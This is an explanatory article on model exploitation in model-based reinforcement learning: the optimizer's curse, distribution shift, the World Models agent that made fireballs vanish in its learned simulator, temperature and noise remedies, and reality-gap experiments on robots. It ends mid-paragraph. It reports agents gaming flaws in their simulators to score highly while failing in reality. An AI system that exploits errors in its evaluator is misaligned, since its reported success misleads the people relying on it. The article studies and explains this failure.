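# Policies That Exploit Errors in Their Own Learned Simulators

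## How a policy is trained inside a learned simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some methods train the agent in a model of the environment instead of the real one. The model is a neural network trained on recordings of the real environment. An agent trained this way can score almost perfectly in its model of a game and then do no better than chance in the game itself. Researchers call this failure *model exploitation*, which means that the agent gains reward in the model through the model's errors, with no matching gain in the real environment.

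### States, actions and returns

A pole hinged to a cart is a convenient example because it has been a standard test problem for decades. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used a real cart and pole in *PILCO*. The pole starts out hanging down, and a controller has to swing it up and keep it balanced by pushing the cart along a track.

The *state* is the information that, together with the next push, determines what happens next. Here it is four numbers, the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* is a horizontal force of up to 10 newtons in either direction. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, in this case the laws of mechanics. A *reward* is a number that measures how well things are going at each step. Deisenroth and Rasmussen instead use a cost, which is zero at the target and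 approaches one far away from it. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward equal to its negative. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Their policy was a function with 305 parameters, and training it means adjusting them.

What the training tries to maximize is the *return*, the total reward over a run. Many methods weight the near future more heavily. They multiply a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that the return is

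$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter, here 100. Other methods fix the length of a run and add up the rewards. Because outcomes may depend on chance, both approaches rank policies by expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

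### The training loop

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop in its simplest form before adding repairs. The agents are simulated bodies, such as a swimmer, a hopper and a humanoid, in the physics engine MuJoCo. In these experiments MuJoCo stands in for reality, and the learned model is a neural network trained to imitate MuJoCo.

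The training loop starts by running a policy, untrained at first, in the real environment and storing every transition (the state, the action, and the next state). Kurutach and colleagues collected 3,000 steps in each round, or 6,000 for the humanoid, and set aside a third of them for validation.

A neural network then learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. This network is the *dynamics model*, also called a *world model*, and training sets its parameters $\phi$ to minimize the one-step prediction error over the $N$ transitions in the training data. If $s'_i$ is the state that followed state $s_i$ and action $a_i$ in the $i$-th transition, and $\hat{f}_\phi$ is the network's prediction, that error is

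$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{f}_\phi(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \rVert^2 .$$

This is the average squared distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. In practice the network predicts the change in state, which is easier to learn when a single step changes little. Validation error determines when training stops. So far this is ordinary supervised learning, and it minimizes error only on the kinds of state and action that occur in the recordings.

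Now the model becomes a simulator. The program puts it in a starting state, takes an action from the policy, has the model predict the next state, and feeds that prediction back in as if it had been observed. After 100 or 200 such steps it has a *rollout*, a whole imagined run. The expected total reward over such rollouts is the *model return*,

$$\hat{\eta}(\theta; \phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \hat{f}_\phi(s_t, a_t),$$

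where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $T$ for the length of the run. The *real return* $\eta(\theta)$ is the same sum with the true dynamics in place of $\hat{f}_\phi$. Kurutach and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so whatever separates the two figures comes from wrongly predicted states.

An optimizer then changes $\theta$ to raise the model return. It can differentiate through the chain of predictions, or it can treat the model as a black box and make actions more likely when they appear in rollouts with high returns. Kurutach and colleagues got more stable learning from the black-box approach. Differentiating assumes that the model's slopes match those of the real dynamics, but the one-step error does not train the network to match them. Their black-box method uses 50,000 imagined samples per batch, compared with 3,000 real steps in a whole round.

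When the return predicted by the model stops rising, researchers run the new policy in the real environment, add the resulting transitions to the dataset, and retrain the network. They repeat this loop until the policy performs well in the real environment. Between deployments, the optimization gets no feedback from that environment, so a model error that raises the predicted return counts as an improvement.

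### Training a policy or planning with the model

An agent can also use a learned model while it acts. In *planning*, the agent uses the model at each step to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, takes the first action, observes the actual resulting state, and searches again. Planning doesn't require a trained policy, but it requires the model at every step, whereas a policy trained in a model no longer needs the model once training ends.

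Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe a planner of this kind, called "visual foresight", in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review based largely on their own robots. A network trained on the robot's unattended practice predicts the camera's next images, given the arm's movements. A person then supplies a picture of the desired result, or marks a pixel on an object and the place it should move to, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted video ends close to the goal. A single model could be used both to put an apple on a plate and to fold shorts. The review lists as one limitation that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model, which makes performance inconsistent.

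Planning with a learned model and training a policy inside one are equally exposed to model error. Both select whatever scores best in prediction, and an action can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Atkeson made this point about planners in the 1990s in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, writing that the planning process "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". Planning does have the advantage that each new search starts from an observed state, so a bad plan can be replaced before it finishes, whereas a policy keeps acting on whatever it learned in the model until the next round of training. But the first action of a bad plan is still carried out, and on a physical robot that one action can be enough to cause damage.

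### Why accept the risk

Collecting real experience is slow, and on hardware it wears out the machine. Ibarz and colleagues report that a model-free method, which learns directly from real trials without a dynamics model, needed a little over two hours of interaction to learn to stack Lego blocks, while a model-based method took about ten minutes in a comparable experiment. Deisenroth and Rasmussen's controller learned to swing up and balance the real pole from 17.5 seconds of experience, and a harder version with two linked pendulums took 60 to 90 seconds. On the MuJoCo bodies, Kurutach and colleagues matched the model-free methods with roughly a hundredth of the data.

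The saving comes from reusing stored transitions. The simplest model-free methods use each batch of experience to improve the policy once and then discard it, while a model is trained on all the experience so far and can then generate as much practice as computing time allows. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal ran five "mental trials" in the model after each actual attempt to swing up a simulated pendulum. With a model trained beforehand on five demonstrations, the learner achieved a good swing-up after two or three attempts.

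The humanoid run of Kurutach and colleagues took about 360,000 seconds, or four days, of computing time on a single graphics processor, most of it spent fitting models. But a learned model can take less computation to run than the environment it imitates. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, a physics simulator may have to solve complex equations at every step, while a network can work in a compressed representation.

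People turn to a learned model because real data are scarce, but scarce data also make the model inaccurate. Atkeson worked with a robot arm whose full dynamics model would have had 21 inputs, and he saw no prospect of getting an accurate one from the few trials available, even near a single successful movement. Waiting for an accurate model would have given up most of the speed that made the method attractive. Anyone who uses the method where it helps most is therefore optimizing against a model with sizable errors.

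### Telling model exploitation from its neighbors

The basic diagnostic is to run a policy in both the model and the real environment, from the same kinds of starting state, and compare the two returns. Tracking both returns throughout training is more informative, because a constant gap may be harmless: if the model overestimates every policy's return by the same amount, the policy that scores best in the model is still the best in the real environment. The gap is a concern when the model return climbs while the real return stalls or falls. Kurutach and colleagues show this pattern on the swimmer task, with a policy trained in a single learned model. By the end of policy optimization in each round, predicted performance had risen and real performance had fallen.

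Under this test, a policy that is merely undertrained has a poor return in the model as well as in the real environment, and further optimization should raise both returns.

A policy that exploits a *learned* model of a game has found a trick that the game does not contain. Exploiting a bug in a hand-written simulator is easy to confuse with this, and anecdotes about the two often appear together. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the program let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp out through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. Nobody had intended either trick, but the agents trained and competed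 in the same MuJoCo environment, so box surfing works every time and a comparison of returns between training and competition would show no gap.

The distinction between hand-written and learned simulators is less sharp when the policy is meant for a physical robot, because the hand-written engine is then also only a model of the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) ignores where a model came from and considers only whether the model and the environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The origin still matters a good deal to someone who has to fix the fault. A programmer can find and change the line of code that permits box surfing, but a learned model's errors can't be traced to a particular line. They tend to occur where the training data were sparse, and they move when the network is retrained.

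Checks that avoid the real environment tend to miss when a policy is exploiting the model's errors. A low one-step error on held-out data is weak evidence that the model will be accurate for a new policy, because those data come from earlier policies and the new one may visit different states. Kurutach and colleagues also tried to decide when to stop optimizing by testing the policy inside the model from held-out starting states. This was not enough, because the model repeated the same errors during testing. Only real rollouts can show whether the policy is exploiting the model, but they require the real-world interaction that the method was meant to reduce. In *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, real rollouts are not allowed until training is over.

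Even if the real return were always available, it would not be the ideal signal for when to stop training the policy. When Kurutach and colleagues used real performance to decide when to end each round of policy training, they got worse results than with some of the alternatives. They thought the rule was too cautious, so the policy explored too little and the dynamics model was poorly trained as a result. Letting the policy exploit some of the model's errors seems to be useful, provided that the next round of data corrects them.

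### From model bias to model exploitation

The older name for the problem is *model bias*. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used it in 2011 for the assumption, built into most model-based methods, that the learned model resembles the environment closely enough. They traced the problem to Schaal's paper, Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, and Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997). The problem seems to have been described before it had a settled name. Schneider reports a controller that crashed because its best path in the model strayed far from the data, but he does not call this bias. The term is a little unfortunate, because statisticians use "bias" for the part of the error that remains however much data you collect, and much of the trouble here comes from having too little data.

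By 2018 the terminology was changing. Kurutach and colleagues still wrote of model bias, but they also wrote that the policy "tends to exploit" regions where the model was trained on too little data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits the term "model exploitation" to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Model bias is a defect in the model that exists whether or not anyone trains a policy in it, while model exploitation is what happens when an optimizer acts on that defect.

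## Why optimization seeks out a model's favorable errors

An optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value. This selection makes the winner's estimate too high on average, even when the estimates as a group are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where a manager chooses among several investments based on analysts' estimates of their value. The same reasoning applies to policies in a learned simulator, where the model return is the estimate and the real return is the true value.

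### The optimizer's curse

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$ its estimated value, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error. A person who picks it and expects to receive its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

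Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require equal true values. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b .$$

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of $i^*$. The right-hand side is one fixed option's error, which averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof assumes nothing else about the errors, so they can differ in size, be non-normal or be correlated.

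A trained network has fixed errors, so "on average" here means across the networks that the same procedure could have produced from other recordings or other initial weights. Zero average error is a generous assumption for a neural network, whose predictions far from its data may be biased in one direction. The proof shows that the problem doesn't require the model to be optimistic overall.

The effect grows slowly with the number of options, roughly in line with $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ options. For equally good options with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 1.54 standard deviations with 10 options. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options, 3.2 for 1,000, and 4.9 for a million.

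Real differences between the options make the effect smaller. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures for this case were too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when $\Delta = 1$ (originally 0.22) and 0.07 when $\Delta = 3$. This suggests that model errors matter more late in policy training than early. At first the candidates include policies that fall over and policies that don't, and a moderately wrong model is accurate enough to tell them apart. Later the optimizer is choosing between policies of nearly equal merit, and the model's errors may determine which one it picks.

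Errors that the options share also do less harm. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the winner is usually overestimated. If the errors always match, the chance is 50 percent and the bias disappears. Similar policies tend to share errors in a learned model because they pass through similar states, so a million slightly different policies provide far fewer than a million independent chances of a favorable error.

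### Why uneven errors are worse

So far the errors have all been the same size. In that case, if nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though the person choosing expects too much from it. When the errors differ in size, the option with the highest estimate can be a bad choice.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a small example. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One estimate is exactly right, at 50. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their estimates are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest estimate therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

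The larger example below is closer to a policy search. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 familiar actions and 3 for the 10 unfamiliar ones.

To work out what the winner is really worth, we need the expected true value of an action given its estimate. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error has variance $\sigma^2$, then

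$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between actions. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate toward the mean, more strongly when the error is large. For a familiar action the fraction is $1/(1 + 0.01)$, or 0.99, so the estimate needs almost no correction. For an unfamiliar one it is $1/(1 + 9)$, or 0.1, so nine tenths of a high estimate is error.

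The estimates of the unfamiliar actions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.16. The highest of the ten averages $1.54 \times 3.16$, or about 4.9, and that action's true value averages about 0.49. Among the familiar actions, the highest estimate is about 3.3, and that action's true value is about 3.2. An unfamiliar action has the highest estimate overall about four times in five. When it does, its estimate averages about 5.5 and its true value about 0.55. An agent that ignores the ten unfamiliar actions gets 3.2 on average, while one that picks the highest estimate from all 1,000 gets about 1.1.

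Smith and Winkler propose applying this kind of Bayesian adjustment before choosing. It would work almost perfectly here, because an unfamiliar action would need an estimate of 32, about ten standard deviations above the mean, to beat a familiar one after shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies a related model to experimental results and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. But the adjustment requires the spread of the true values and the size of each error, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where those distributions would come from. An ordinary dynamics model outputs a predicted state without indicating how far off it might be.

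### How optimization moves the policy away from the data

In a learned dynamics model, an action is familiar if both the action and the state it is taken in resemble those in the recordings. Training barely constrains the network's predictions far from the recordings, so they can be badly wrong in either direction.

At the start of a round, the policy is close to the one that produced the latest recordings, so the model is fairly accurate for it. Each update changes the policy's actions, and the new actions lead to new states. If the model is too pessimistic about these states, the predicted return falls and the optimizer moves the policy away from them. If the model is too optimistic, the predicted return rises and the optimizer continues in that direction. The result is *distribution shift*, a difference between the states and actions the model was trained on and those the new policy visits.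 The policy thus comes to exploit the poorly sampled regions that Kurutach and colleagues described. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise write in *World Models* (2018) that policies that succeed only in the model usually do so by visiting states away from the training distribution.

An optimizer can favor unfamiliar states without any built-in preference for them, because the model's errors there are larger in both directions and selection keeps the favorable ones. Unfavorable errors also do harm, since the agent may never try a good action that the model undervalues, whereas running the policy in the real environment exposes an overvalued one.

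A favorable error can make a failed attempt look successful. *WoVR* (2026), which describes a method for training robot policies in a learned simulator, reports that errors accumulate over long rollouts until the predictions look plausible but are physically wrong. Some of these rollouts show the task being completed when the real attempt failed, so a policy trained on them is rewarded for actions that fail in reality.

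### Why held-out validation misses it

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers detect overfitting by testing the network on data held out from training. This works when the held-out data come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. Policy optimization breaks that condition because it changes the inputs after the test. Kurutach and colleagues conclude that standard countermeasures such as regularization (penalizing needlessly complicated models) and cross-validation are not sufficient, because these methods can ensure accuracy only on states from the same distribution as the data.

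The example with 1,000 actions shows how misleading the test can be. If the held-out data contain only familiar actions, the typical measured error is 0.1, but the model overestimates an unfamiliar action by about 4.9 when that action wins. Even a test on all 1,000 actions would give a root-mean-square error of only 0.32, because the ten unfamiliar actions are averaged with 990 familiar ones.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried testing the policy inside the model from held-out starting states. This can detect a policy that does well only from the states it practiced on, but not one that depends on a model error, because the same model produces the score. In Smith and Winkler's setting, an independent second estimate of the winning option would be right on average, since the luck that made it win would not carry over. A second run through the same model is not independent, because the model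 still has the same errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, therefore recommends separate physical tests and warns against judging a policy by imagined return alone.

### What makes the problem worse

Kurutach and colleagues write that expressive models such as deep neural networks severely aggravate the problem. Their own dynamics model had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, with over a million weights between them. In the first round on most tasks, they trained it on about 2,000 transitions. Many settings of the weights fit so few transitions about equally well but disagree elsewhere, and training settles on one of them more or less by accident. A linear model can also be badly wrong, but its predictions can't have a narrow peak in a small region of the state space. Kurutach and colleagues note that the most impressive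 results in robot learning up to then had come from linear models, although these do not scale well to complicated dynamics. They did not vary the network's size on its own, so their claim about flexibility rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

**Stronger search.** The table extends the earlier example to other numbers of candidates, always with one unfamiliar action in every hundred. The averages cover all draws, whether the selected action is familiar or unfamiliar.

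| Actions compared | Unfamiliar action wins | Average predicted value of winner | Average true value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | almost always | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 nearly triples the predicted value and cuts the true value by more than half. Only one of the 100 candidates is an unfamiliar action, and its error usually isn't favorable enough for it to be selected. The larger search includes a hundred unfamiliar actions, and at least one is almost certain to have a very favorable error. Searching even more candidates would raise the true value again, but by only a tenth as much as it would raise the predicted value.

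Search can also be stronger because it uses more information. An optimizer that follows the model's gradients can climb toward a narrow peak that random sampling would probably miss. The survey *World Models* (2026), which is separate from Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, describes gradient-based policy learning as highly efficient but more vulnerable to model errors.

*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a further problem in agents that add a planner to a learned policy. Such agents often use a *value function*, a network that estimates total future reward. The methods the paper considers train this network only on the policy's actions, while the planner searches more widely and picks other actions. The planner can therefore settle on actions whose value the network overestimates. Because training computes each new value estimate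 partly from the estimates for later states, these overestimates enter the training targets and are reinforced instead of corrected.

Strong search does not always open a large gap between predicted and actual returns, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that improves its actions by following gradients through a learned model, which should make it prone to exploiting the model's errors. The paper compares predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up, using three training runs with ten test episodes each, and finds only small differences. It suggests that these are small because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. This is one fairly simple task, and the paper acknowledges that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

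**Many action dimensions.** If we divide the range of each dimension into ten intervals, a three-dimensional action space has 1,000 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million. Recording 3,000 actions would reach at most 0.3 percent of the million cells. This overstates the difficulty because a network generalizes between neighboring cells, but the unfamiliar share of the space still grows quickly. The experimental evidence is indirect. Kurutach and colleagues found that the plain method can work well on low-dimensional tasks with simple dynamics but was highly unstable on harder ones. Those tasks differ in more than their number of dimensions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the instability comes from dimensionality.

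**Access to the model's hidden state.** Ha and Schmidhuber's dynamics model is a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of what has happened so far, called the *hidden state*. Their policy receives this hidden state along with a compressed version of the current image. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state rather than only the screen. The policy can then respond to internal quantities that don't exist in the real game, and learn actions that push the hidden state into configurations with high predicted reward. Even a small policy can do this; theirs was a linear function with 1,088 parameters, compared with about 1.7 million in the recurrent network.

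Withholding the hidden state would also deprive the policy of useful information about what is likely to happen next. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in the real environment of a car-racing game, adding the hidden state to its inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906.

### Would a more accurate model solve the problem?

A perfect model would solve it, since there would be no errors to exploit. Short of perfection, the answer depends on which errors shrink.

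Suppose that more data of the usual kind reduced the error on the 990 familiar actions from 0.1 to 0.01. A held-out test on familiar actions would show a tenfold improvement. An unfamiliar action would still be chosen about four times in five, and would still be worth about 0.55 when chosen, because the errors that determine the choice would not have changed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the similar point that a model with low prediction error can still rank two policies in the wrong order. The paper's guarantee against large mistakes of this kind depends on the largest error over all states and actions, not the average.

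If the error on the ten unfamiliar actions were 1 instead of 3, it would still be ten times as large as the error on the familiar ones. But the optimizer would choose an unfamiliar action only about 12 percent of the time, and half of that action's estimated value would be real.

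## The fireball exploit in World Models, and noise as a remedy

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a video game, trained a network to model it, and then trained an agent entirely inside that model. In early attempts, the agent survived in the model by stopping the monsters from attacking, which is impossible in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random produced a policy that also worked in the real game.

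### The game and the learned model

The game, Take Cover, is a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay still. Its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive runs.

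The data came from 10,000 runs of a policy that moved at random. An image encoder learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, which serve as the state. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next state from the current state, the action and its memory of the run so far. It also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame.

A monster may or may not fire, so a single best guess about the next state cannot cover both outcomes. For each of the 64 numbers, the network outputs a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, each with its own center, width and weight. One curve can then cover the values for an attack and another the values for a pause, whereas a single curve would have to spread across both.

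In a rollout, the program draws each next state at random from this distribution. The rollout ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50 percent. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than deciding each death at random, because death is unlikely at any one step. The cutoff may also have made the model easier to exploit, since an action with a 40 percent predicted chance of death never ended the rollout.

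The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters, one for each of the 64 state numbers and 1,024 numbers from the network's memory. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 candidate policies per generation, averaged each one's survival time over 16 rollouts in the model, and used the results to generate the next 64. The search used neither the real game nor any images. The model moved the agent in the chosen direction, stopped it at the walls and followed several fireballs at once, but it could not keep track of the exact number of monsters.

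### How the agent put out the fireballs

In the first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Dharna and colleagues group this case with others in which an agent exploits a flaw in its environment rather than in its reward. Survival was the right goal, but the model wrongly predicted how the agent's movements would affect the fireballs.

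Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such exploits partly to states outside the training data. In Take Cover, a random policy survives for 210 steps on average, so the recordings contain few examples of long survival. A full rollout in the model lasts ten times as long as an average recording. The longer a policy survives, the more it depends on predictions for situations that are rare in the training data.

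They also blame the policy's access to the network's hidden state. If some internal pattern precedes a fireball, the policy could respond with a movement that disrupts the pattern. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a Take Cover policy without the hidden state, so we can't tell how much the exploit depended on it. They also don't report how often the exploit worked or what the policy that used it scored in the real game.

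### Raising the temperature

The remedy changes how the program draws the next state. Normally it draws each of the 64 numbers in two steps: it picks one of the five curves at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and then draws a value from that curve. The *temperature*, written $\tau$, changes both steps. Ha and Schmidhuber took the method from an earlier network for generating sketches by Ha and Eck. If curve $j$ has weight $w_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the adjusted values are

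$$w_j' = \frac{w_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_i w_i^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_j' = \sigma_j\sqrt{\tau}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. A lower temperature favors the curve with the largest weight and narrows all the curves, so the predictions become nearly deterministic. A higher temperature evens out the weights and widens the curves, so unlikely events happen more often.

Suppose one curve represents a pause, with a weight of 0.9, and another represents an attack, with a weight of 0.1. The chance of drawing the attack is 10 percent at $\tau = 1$, about 13 percent at 1.15 and 16 percent at 1.30. It falls to 1.2 percent at 0.5 and to less than one in a billion at 0.1. The real model is more complicated, because it makes 64 separate draws per step and no single curve represents an attack, but temperature shifts its predictions in the same direction.

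*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, reports the same scores as the longer paper. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then ran each agent 100 times in the real game. The ± figures show how much the score varied from run to run.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
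|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

The score in the model falls with every increase in temperature. In the real game, the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures do no better than random movement. The real score peaks at a temperature of 1.15, where it is well above the 750 steps needed to solve the task, and then drops at 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that if the temperature is too high, the model becomes too difficult for the agent to learn anything. However, the agent trained at 1.30 was much more consistent, and they describe its strategy as less risky.

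With 100 runs each, the average scores at temperatures 1.00 and 1.15 have standard errors of about 51 and 56 steps, so the 224-step difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But the spreads come from repeated runs of an already trained agent. They don't measure how much the scores would change if someone trained new agents at the same temperatures.

### When the monsters never fire

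At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. This, rather than an agent putting out fireballs, explains the first row of the table, with 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber call the failure *mode collapse*, meaning that the model produces only some of the kinds of outcome it should. The model keeps drawing from the curves that represent no attack and never switches to the ones in which a fireball forms.

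The network had learned to generate fireballs and did so at higher temperatures, but at a temperature of 0.10 the sampling method suppressed them. Nearly every policy would then survive to the end, so the evolutionary search had almost no basis for favoring policies that dodged. The resulting agent's score in the real game was close to that of random movement. Ha and Schmidhuber say it did worse than random, but the difference is only 17 steps.

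The fireball trick, by contrast, required particular movements. An agent that moved differently would still have faced fireballs in the same model. Comparing model and real scores can't distinguish these two failures, because both produce a high score in the model and a low one in the game. Running a random policy in the model would help distinguish them. If that policy also survives for 2,100 steps, the model is too easy for any agent, whereas an exploit should let the trained agent survive much longer than the random one. The published results include no such test. The cause of the low real score at a temperature of 0.50 is also unclear, since Ha and Schmidhuber discuss mode collapse only at 0.10.

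### Why randomness helps

A deterministic model responds the same way every time, so an agent can rely on a long chain of precise errors. Suppose a trick works only if 20 movements in a row each have the predicted effect. If each has a 99 percent chance of doing so, the trick works 82 percent of the time. If noise lowers each movement's chance to 90 percent, the trick works only 12 percent of the time. Averaged over 16 rollouts, it no longer looks much better than ordinary dodging, which holds up better under noise because the agent can see where a fireball has gone and adjust.

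Higher temperatures also make the simulated game harder, because fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no apparent reason. An agent that has practiced under these conditions may keep a larger safety margin than the real game requires. This would explain why the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the model.

Blocking the exploit and making practice harder could both have contributed to the improvement. Ha and Schmidhuber write that temperature controls "the tradeoff between realism and exploitability", but they don't count how often agents put out fireballs at each temperature, so we can't say how much each effect contributed.

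### Noise in earlier robot simulations

Robotics researchers had tried adding noise to simulations long before *World Models*, which doesn't cite that work. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested it on Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The "reality gap" is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the robot. They wrote their simulator's equations by hand, rather than training a network, and set the constants from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors.

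They evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times at each of three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the robot, and twice that amount. They then loaded the networks onto the robot and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, out of ten. The average scores for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp task they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

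One network evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees each time, which let the simulated robot circle the room forever. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off this path and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

Too much noise created a different exploit. One lamp-seeking network drove forward only when the sensors on both sides picked up enough light. When the robot faced the lamp directly, each sensor's reading was just below that level, but in the double-noise simulation random fluctuations regularly pushed both readings above it. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall.

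The marks were subjective, and there were only five runs per condition. Still, the double-noise example complicates the idea that more randomness makes a simulator safer, because evolution had produced a strategy that depended on the noise. Jakobi and colleagues had also wanted to test whether noise beyond the measured amount could blur the simulator's other inaccuracies, an idea they called an "envelope of noise", but they judged the support inconclusive. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) later developed the idea and set out conditions under which controllers evolved in simulation should work on a real robot.

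The form of the noise also matters. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that simulators usually added noise to each sensor independently, although groups of real sensors sometimes vary together. Controllers transferred better when she included correlated noise. The Take Cover model similarly draws its 64 numbers without modeling correlations between their random variations. Raising the temperature adds randomness but doesn't introduce those correlations.

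### Later tests in learned simulators

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, repeated the Take Cover experiment with the same kind of model and the same amount of random data. Without adjusting the temperature, their agent survived for 849 ± 499 steps in the real game over 1,000 runs, close to the 868 steps that Ha and Schmidhuber report at a temperature of 1. But they note in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether they found a smaller improvement or none. The best-known number in the table, 1,092, therefore has weaker support than the 868 steps at a temperature of 1.

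Their own method uses *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Researchers normally use it only while training a network, to reduce overfitting. Wellmer and Kwok also kept it on while the policy trained in the model, with a new selection at every step. Each selection gives slightly different predictions, so a movement that triggers an error at one step may not trigger it at the next. In Take Cover, this raised the policy's score in the real game fairly modestly, from 849 to 933.

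The effect was much larger in the car-racing game, where the tests compared dropout with ordinary random noise added to the predicted state. The policies trained entirely in the learned model, using recordings of a driver that was mostly expert and partly random.

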